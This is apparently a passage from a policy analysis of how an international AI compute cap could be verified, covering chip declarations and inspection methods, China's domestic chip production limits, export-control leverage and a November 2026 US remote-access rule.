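| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Share of 3 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
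|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.003% | 1 year | 99 years |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 8,000 | 0.3% | 4 days | 1 year |
| 30,000 | 1% | 23 hours | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 10% | 2 hours | 10 days |

The time needed depends only on the number of missing chips. For a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an error of 1% is 1,000 chips, which would take a month to reach the ceiling. For the United States, with perhaps 14 million, the same error is 140,000 chips, which could complete the larger run in three weeks. A rule that tolerated a 1% error from everyone would therefore let the countries with the most chips leave the most uncounted.

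A lower ceiling requires a more accurate count. To be sure that nobody could do a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors could miss no more than about 80 H100-equivalents, the equivalent of five of the 16-chip clusters that the agreement lets people keep unmonitored. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, they could miss about 8,000. That would still be demanding, but it is within the range that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies might manage.

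These figures are a worst case for the inspectors. The hidden chips would have to work together, and a training run spread over many small sites would be slower. The chips would need electricity, engineers and spare parts, each of which would add to the risk of discovery. They would also wear out, so if inspectors tracked all new production, the hidden stock would shrink every year. But if better training methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a stock that lost a fifth of its chips annually would still become more dangerous.

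### How inspectors could check a declaration

Sales records are the best starting point for counting foreign chips, because the seller can list what it shipped. The estimate for legal imports has the narrowest range of the four sources, but that range is still 175,000 H100-equivalents wide, nearly six times the 30,000 in the example. Avellar and Grunewald give checks of export documents a low rating for effectiveness. Chips often pass through distributors and small resellers, and documents can be forged, so a record may show who first bought a chip but not who has it now.

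ChinaTalk's total also includes any chips that failed before the agreement. If 5% of 3 million chips had burned out, an honest government would have to explain why 150,000 were missing, and many owners would have no proof of what they threw away. A dishonest government could claim that chips it had hidden had burned out.

For Chinese-made chips, inspectors could try to work out how many the factories produced. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates this from the number of silicon wafers that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can process, and from its yield, the share of processors on a wafer that work. A small error in the yield changes the estimate a lot. SemiAnalysis expects Ascend production to use up to 20,000 wafers a month, or 100,000 in five months. If each wafer holds 70 Ascend processors, raising the assumed yield by one percentage point adds 70,000 processors to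 the five-month total. That is enough for 35,000 of Huawei's two-processor 910C chips, or about 27,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the 30,000 in the example. Factory records would show the actual yield, but Huawei and SMIC would regard them as highly sensitive. Inspectors could also count the fast memory that every finished chip needs, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on Huawei's output. Stockpiled and smuggled memory would make that count uncertain too.

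Satellite images are most useful for finding large sites. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating because an image from August 2026 showed coloured streaks on its cooling-tower fans, of the kind that moving objects leave. *Huawei Horinger* combines such images with a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Ascend chips to estimate 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

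The power estimate is probably better than the chip estimate, because different chips do very different amounts of work for the same electricity. The Horinger figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the building's chips needed half that, it could hold 162,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger's efficiency, 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents in one place would draw about 63 megawatts, which would be hard to disguise. A site with 1,000 would draw about 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings. Neither power use nor cooling reveals chips in storage.

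Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and suggest two cheaper tests. In the first, an inspector picks chips at random and asks their owner to send them in at short notice. In the second, trusted computers at known locations measure how quickly a chip responds. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast response proves that the chip is nearby. This test can't track chips during shipping or storage.

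Both tests would reveal if registered chips had gone elsewhere. They would not find unregistered chips, because inspectors can only draw a random sample from the register. To find those, inspectors would depend on challenge inspections, intelligence and informers. A challenge inspection requires someone to suspect a particular building first and, under the MIRI agreement, also requires Beijing's consent.

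Combining methods would help considerably. If Nvidia's records showed 10,000 chips going to a Chinese company that declared 7,000, inspectors would know to ask the company about the other 3,000. No such cross-check exists for chips made, sold and used in one country. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records. It concluded that its count was almost certainly too low, because it included only chips that appeared in those records.

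### How other first declarations turned out

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, whose members listed their large warships, and START, which inspectors verified with hundreds of visits in its first few years. Both treaties covered weapons that are big, few and hard to move secretly. Three declarations of nuclear material and chemical weapons are closer comparisons for chips.

South Africa is the encouraging case. It had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its first declaration listed its nuclear material without mentioning that some had come from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed that only in 1993. IAEA inspectors used old operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much material the plant could have made, and compared that with what South Africa had declared. They found no sign that the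 declaration was incomplete, but the work took about two years, even though the government wanted to be believed and let them go almost anywhere.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors pointed to several operations over a longer period. The IAEA asked to examine two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors found the discrepancy because plutonium changes with age in ways a laboratory can measure. Inspectors counting chips would instead have to match serial numbers against the seller's list.

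Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that everything on the list was destroyed, but Syria also had a stock it had not declared, which those checks did not remove. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, Syria amended it repeatedly, and in 2017 government forces used the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 places might have links to the chemical weapons programme, compared with about two dozen that Syria had originally declared.

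China's position would differ from all three. Its AI chips are mostly lawful commercial goods, and thousands of companies, universities and local governments may own some. Beijing itself may not know the total. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is not a crime within China, so most owners could register theirs with little to fear from their own government. If Washington also promised not to prosecute their suppliers, owners might register many of the missing chips. The updates every 90 days would also let China correct honest mistakes. But American officials could not tell an honest correction from a reluctant confession, and after a few large ones they might stop believing the register.

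### The same demand on Washington

The United States would have to submit a register too, and in some ways its task would be easier than China's. A few declarations from the largest data-centre operators would cover most of its AI chips, and those companies' financial accounts and building permits are largely public. But the rest of the chips are spread among smaller cloud companies, laboratories, universities and the armed forces. As an example of what an owner must declare, the agreement gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

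*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* shows that outsiders can see little of how these chips are used. It estimates that around 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are commercially available to rent. When ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, none would say.

Chinese inspectors would also start with less evidence. Washington can ask Nvidia what it shipped to China, but Beijing cannot make Nvidia disclose its sales to American customers. It would have to rely on records that Washington chose to hand over, just as Washington would have to rely on Huawei's. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world's stock by about one million H100-equivalents because of inconsistent data on the American company Oracle. That is as much as it attributes to all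 Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips. An American register could contain an equally innocent mistake of that size, but Chinese officials would have reason to ask where the missing chips were.

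## How far can China supply its own AI chips?

China makes enough AI chips to run many of its own models, but its leading labs still train mostly on Nvidia's. A shortage of fast memory limits how many chips it can make, and older chipmaking machines limit how powerful each one can be. On current forecasts, a Chinese lab could begin very large training runs entirely on Chinese chips between late 2028 and 2030, though China would still make far fewer chips than the United States designs.

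### What Huawei makes now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Google's chips widen the gap, since its partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them between July and September alone, according to Epoch AI.

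The 2025 figure is equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. That year, Huawei made about two of its 910C chips for every older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates the 910B at a third of an H100.

Many of these chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* (The Decoder) reports an estimate that Huawei got around export controls to stockpile over 2.9 million TSMC dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip. Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026. About a million of the year's chips, or some 500,000 H100-equivalents, could be made without foreign memory.

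### Why lithography holds back each chip

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones and exposes the same layer several times. This is slower and costlier, and each extra exposure can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about twofold until 2030.

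China is trying to make both kinds of machine. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of Chinese DUV machines had begun. These machines could protect SMIC from a foreign embargo but would not produce finer patterns than the ones it already has.

The EUV work is at an earlier stage. Mint's *China Close To Cracking Tech Code That Controls The World?* describes a reported prototype in Shenzhen that combines Chinese technology with reverse-engineered parts and is not ready for commercial production. In October the startup Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source at a fair and claimed an output of 15 watts. ASML was selling machines with 250-watt sources by 2019, and a machine with a weaker source processes fewer wafers an hour. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source,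 far below ASML's*, the company did not switch the source on at the fair, and analysts think commercial use is three to five years away. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and positioning systems. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

### SMIC's capacity and yield

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors on a 7-nanometre process, the kind Ascend chips need, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

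Low yields make the shortage worse, particularly for large dies. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so the yield, or share of good dies, falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950, would have a yield of about 35%. One of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size used in the 910C, would have a yield of about 18%. Switching to the smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer, but each chip would have less computing power.

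Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three months on similar TSMC processes. Improvements SMIC makes today would therefore not reach customers until well into next year.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

An AI chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the memory is too slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies next to the processor and connecting them with thousands of tiny wires. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the rule took effect.

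China's main domestic supplier of high-bandwidth memory, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is about to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in many current AI chips. Only 20% to 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A company would not normally begin production with such a low yield, so the decision suggests that the memory is in very short supply. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

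Huawei's product range reflects the shortage. Half of its 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which seem to use slower but more plentiful memory. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request, because that stage depends less on memory speed. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

### Packaging and Huawei's plans

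Packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into one working chip, is a relative strength of Chinese industry. Chinese firms have done it for foreign companies for decades, and the tools are mostly free of export controls. Huawei's plans rely on it heavily. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in early 2027, about nine months ahead of schedule, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Each generation should have roughly double the computing power of the last. SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. This approach gets riskier as packages grow, because one bad part can ruin an expensive package.

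Huawei wants to stack processor dies in its later AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already mass-produces a phone chip this way, with 53.5% more transistors for its area, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked dies in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies.

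### Ascend against Nvidia

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In the 4-bit format, used mostly for inference, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT. The gap is smaller once price is included. At an assumed $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind because the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, should be the 970, due in late 2028.

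Huawei tries to close the gap by connecting more chips. Its new Atlas 950 cluster links up to 8,192 of them, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. On paper, the full cluster matches the 4-bit speed of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 racks. But all 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's cluster, data for distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

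Large clusters of weaker chips also use more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger uses an estimated 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice the draw of an actual H100, and Nvidia's later chips do more work per watt than the H100. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 1.8 gigawatts. China can probably supply this, since it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

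Software is another weakness. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools for almost two decades, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is harder to use. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (The Indian Express). This gap could close faster than the others because Chinese labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report CANN's faults.

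### Which models were trained on Chinese chips?

DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. It then tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Alibaba and ByteDance also seem to depend on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia for their best models.

The clearest success on domestic chips came in 2025, when Huawei researchers trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips and achieved 30% of the chips' top speed. This shows that a large training run on Ascends is possible, at least for the company that designed them. An independent lab training a model on Ascends that led the Chinese rankings would be stronger evidence.

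Inference has moved to Chinese chips more quickly than training. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to about 80,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* finds Chinese chips competitive for inference but not for training.

### Does China want foreign chips?

On 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as the country tried to build its own chip industry, and that China was probably "many years behind" (Asianet Newsable, *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). Nvidia had licences to ship the H200 to China but had just stopped doing so.

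The remark about orders may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese companies want. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that by May, Nvidia and its competitor AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to firms with Chinese ties, and Washington had approved 879,868. An application isn't a firm order, and sellers may have asked for more than they expected to deliver. Still, 3.4 million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026, so the sellers evidently expected a lot of interest. Chinese companies would also have little reason to smuggle Nvidia chips or rent them abroad if they didn't want them.

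Beijing has discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's chips. After Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, China's internet regulator told firms not to buy it, citing security. When Trump approved sales of the H200 that December, Chinese officials considered letting companies import it only if they also bought domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that China was rejecting the chips to protect Huawei. Eastland (2025), in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, also reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers.

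China's chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Xu also says Huawei has no plans for large exports because it cannot satisfy customers at home. Beijing appears willing to accept a shortage to build a stronger chip industry.

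Whether China is "many years behind" depends on what one compares. Its chips are estimated to be three to four years behind when compared one to one. In EUV machines, it could be well over a decade behind, because Langdao's claimed output resembles that of Western and Japanese light sources from around 2010. In memory, CXMT is one or two generations behind. Bessent's phrase fits chipmaking equipment best, but it would be misleading about AI as a whole, since Chinese models trail by months.

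### Optimists and sceptics

Forecasts of Chinese output differ widely, mainly because they count different parts. The optimistic ones count processor dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if all the wafers went to Huawei. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* quotes a more modest case, in which half of SMIC's capacity would give Huawei over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, enough for about 2.25 million 910Cs. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to produce only 800,000 to 850,000 dies in all of 2026.

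Sceptics base their estimates on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis itself names as the main limit. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese HBM could support about 600,000 H100-class chips in 2026, assuming a yield of 70%. At the 25% yield that CXMT reportedly gets for HBM3E, the same calculation gives about 210,000. Epoch AI's estimate is even lower.

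| Year | Source | H100-equivalents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3DTested, quoting SemiAnalysis | 1.7 million in the last quarter | Half of SMIC's capacity; unlimited memory |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 880,000 | All memory, including stockpiled and smuggled |
| 2026 | AI Frontiers | 600,000 | Chinese HBM only, at 70% yield |
| 2026 | 3DTested, quoting JP Morgan | About 320,000 | Processor dies made in China |
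| 2026 | Epoch AI | About 120,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| 2027 | Epoch AI | Roughly 500,000 | Chinese HBM only; interpolated at 1% of Nvidia's output |
| 2028 | Epoch AI | Just under 1 million | Chinese HBM only |
| 2030 | Epoch AI | 12 to 18 million | Chinese HBM capacity grows 18-fold in four years |

The table converts dies and chips at the rates given earlier. Apart from the AI Frontiers row, it covers only Huawei. Other Chinese firms add perhaps a third to Huawei's total, though they compete for the same memory. The rows for Chinese HBM leave out chips like the 950PR, so they understate what China could make without foreign parts. Even so, the 2030 figure, which Epoch AI calls optimistic, is below Nvidia's output in 2026.

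### Did export controls slow China down?

Nvidia claims that "overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors". The argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, which helps Huawei fund better ones. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) similarly argues that American sanctions have given SMIC a captive market. ASML's finance chief has warned that a proposed US law would push China to build its own chipmaking tools. Nvidia and ASML both want to sell more to China, but they could still be right.

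Defenders of the controls point to how far Huawei's chip production lags behind Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress much harder, slower and more expensive.

The two sides are partly describing different controls. A ban on selling chips to China gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder to serve them. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand now mostly raises prices. The higher profits may speed up progress in the 2030s, but China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, years before the controls on AI chips. If SMIC could buy EUV machines and Huawei could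 buy Korean memory, China would almost certainly be making more and better chips today.

The controls may have made that goal harder to abandon. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, but Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 supports the claim.

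### When could China do without foreign chips?

Suppose a Chinese lab wants to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's, in three months. At the 30% utilisation Huawei achieved with Pangu, it would need about 430,000 H100-equivalents. If the lab could get a quarter of China's domestic chips, the country would need about 1.7 million in total. The forecasts for chips with Chinese HBM add up to about 1.6 million by the end of 2028. Chips from other firms could bring the date forward by a few months, to the second half of 2028, but poor memory yields or heavy inference demand could delay it to 2030.

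Matching American labs would take longer, because their training runs are growing too. If the largest runs grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power, the late-2030 counterpart of a 10^27 FLOP run today would be about 40 times larger. It would need about 17 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Huawei would make that year at the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range. On these assumptions, China could not match the frontier on its own chips before the early or mid-2030s.

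CXMT's yield is probably the most important thing to watch, because doubling it would let the same wafers provide memory for twice as many chips. Smuggled memory would also help, though Epoch AI calculates that even ten times Huawei's domestic supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. A working EUV machine would matter more in the 2030s than before then, because factories need years to bring new equipment into full production. Tighter controls on chipmaking tools and spare parts could push back all of these dates. Better training methods could let a lab reach the same capability with fewer chips.

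Foreign suppliers can make it much harder for China to compete at the frontier by withholding chips, but they can't keep it below a cap as low as the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM could complete a run of that size in less than a day.

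## Can chip suppliers use exports to bring China in?

Chip suppliers could deny China a large part of the computing power it plans to use, but there is little evidence that this would make Beijing accept a cap. Washington has relaxed its export controls several times in return for minerals or money, but there is no public record of it offering to do so in return for limits on AI.

### How a coalition is supposed to grow

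Coalition-first plans begin with whichever states are willing. Members limit their own AI development and stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to outsiders. They also offer supervised computing power to any country that joins. Each new member makes it harder for the remaining outsiders to find a supplier.

Two proposals on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, describe in some detail how this could work. In MIRI's proposal, the United States and China found the coalition, then use shared computing clusters, export bans and sanctions to bring in all other countries. To keep expertise from leaking out, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or equip forbidden research in any country, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move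 into safer work, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

MIRI expects the coalition's advantage to grow over time, because countries outside it cannot replace their chips as they wear out. It concedes that outsiders could offset this with better algorithms, but thinks that doing so would take a state with little computing power many years. This is plausible for most countries, but China had close to two million H100-equivalents on its own territory by April 2026, and it makes more every year.

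*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could start without either superpower. It would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse outsiders' AI services. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the trigger for each step in advance and have all members act together, so that none faced retaliation alone.

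The 20% thresholds measure a coalition's size but not its control over chips. Together, the European Union and India would pass both, with roughly 21% of world output and 23% of the population, but apart from ASML they control little of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of the chokepoints outside the United States but have only about 7% of output and under 3% of the population.

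A coalition that included these four could probably damage American AI more than Chinese AI. American companies depend on TSMC's factories and Korean memory, while Huawei has a separate, weaker manufacturing chain. But the four rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could pressure them one at a time. According to the proposal itself, even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

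### How much could suppliers take away?

A simple measure of leverage is the share of a state's planned computing power that suppliers could remove by refusing to deliver. If D is domestic supply and M is foreign supply, leverage is M/(D + M). A country that makes 60 chips and imports 40 would lose 40% of its supply.

Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Adding a third for other Chinese firms brings D to about 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added from January to October at data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese. Leverage would be 37% if those rented chips were the only foreign supply, and 57% if China had also received the roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that Washington had approved by May.

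| Year and assumption | Domestic supply (D) | Foreign supply (M) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rented chips only | 1.2 million | 0.7 million | 37% |
| 2026, rented chips and all approved sales | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 57% |
| 2030, foreign supply stays at 1.6 million | 20 million | 1.6 million | 7% |
| 2030, foreign supply grows 2.5-fold a year | 20 million | 62 million | 76% |

The 2030 rows use the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei, again with a third added for other firms. The last row assumes that China's foreign supply would grow as fast as worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024.

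Leverage therefore falls only if Chinese production grows faster than the foreign supply China could otherwise have had. It may not fall much before 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under a million H100-equivalents with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028. Leverage would still be about 55% that year even if foreign supply stayed at its 2026 level.

The formula leaves out chipmaking tools. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) cite assessments that China is 5 to 10 years from producing the design software or EUV machines it needs to be independent of the United States. Suppliers of those tools can limit D as well as M. The formula also counts only new supply and rentals, so it omits the chips already in China, which nobody can withhold.

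Beijing can also reduce the leverage by refusing foreign chips, as it largely did with the H200. Trivium China (2026) calls that refusal "a huge mistake" that protects Chinese chipmakers but hurts AI companies. If Beijing is willing to accept that harm, a threat to withhold chips is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

Falling sales do not always mean that China is refusing the chips, though. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but Washington was blocking the sales for most of that quarter.

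### What has Washington traded its controls for?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, designed its 2022 and 2023 controls to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to the coalition idea. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The rule let close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The rule therefore offered chips in return for joining a regime, but the offer excluded China, and the regime was meant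 to keep chips from China. The United States never enforced the rule and formally scrapped it in November 2026.

Washington has relaxed controls on China itself at least four times since mid-2025:

| Date | What Washington relaxed | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software | Renewed shipments of rare earths |
| July and August 2025 | Restrictions on the H20 | A link to the rare-earth deal, according to the commerce secretary, and a promised 15% of sales revenue |
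| November 2025 | A rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Suspension of China's October controls on rare earths |
| December 2025 | Restrictions on the H200 | 25% of sales revenue |

The table shows that controls justified by national security are negotiable, as the coalition plans require. But Washington bargained with them to relieve a shortage of minerals or to raise money. Neither government appears to have proposed exchanging chips for a limit on training, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond. An official offer would provide some, even if China rejected it.

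### China has export controls too

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics, weapons and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export several of them, in response to American tariffs. China's use of rare earth controls that autumn was the clearest test so far of whether it or the United States could better withstand the other's export controls.

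On 29 September 2025, the US extended its export blacklist to any subsidiary at least 50% owned by a company already on it. Liu (2025) reports in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures".

Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on related equipment and technology. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the regulations resembled American ones. They covered some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and included a 50% ownership rule of their own. A ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American blacklist rule.

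Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October, and each side suspended its new rule. The United States thus suspended an export control about six weeks after issuing it, though its older chip controls stayed in place. The talks also covered tariffs and other disputes, so the result cannot be attributed to rare earths alone, but they evidently gave Beijing a strong position.

A supplier coalition would face the same threat, because its members also buy Chinese minerals. They could build their own refineries, but that takes years, and Huawei and ChangXin could expand in the meantime. How well a threat to withhold chips works in 2030 could depend partly on whether the West replaces Chinese magnets faster than China replaces foreign chips.

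### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS then issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in some two dozen other places, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule took effect on 19 November, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from that date to get a licence.

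The unit combines a chip's speed with the number format it uses. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that an H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. That is 47 times the 16 H100s the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. A Chinese lab renting about 750 H100s without a licence could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 38 days, and could do so at several unconnected sites at once. The threshold is low enough to hinder training a frontier model, which can require tens of thousands of chips, but too high to enforce the MIRI ceiling.

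The rule does introduce some tools that a compute regime would need. Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, the seller must assume the data centre is serving a restricted company. Data centres that share work count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a site's owner also needs permission if it later starts to serve Chinese companies on this scale. These requirements resemble the cloud restrictions in the MIRI plan, which would stop outsiders from using members' chips remotely.

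It also has several gaps:

- It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.
- It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. The largest tenant of two big sites in Johor is probably ByteDance, whose business relies on recommendations.
- Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

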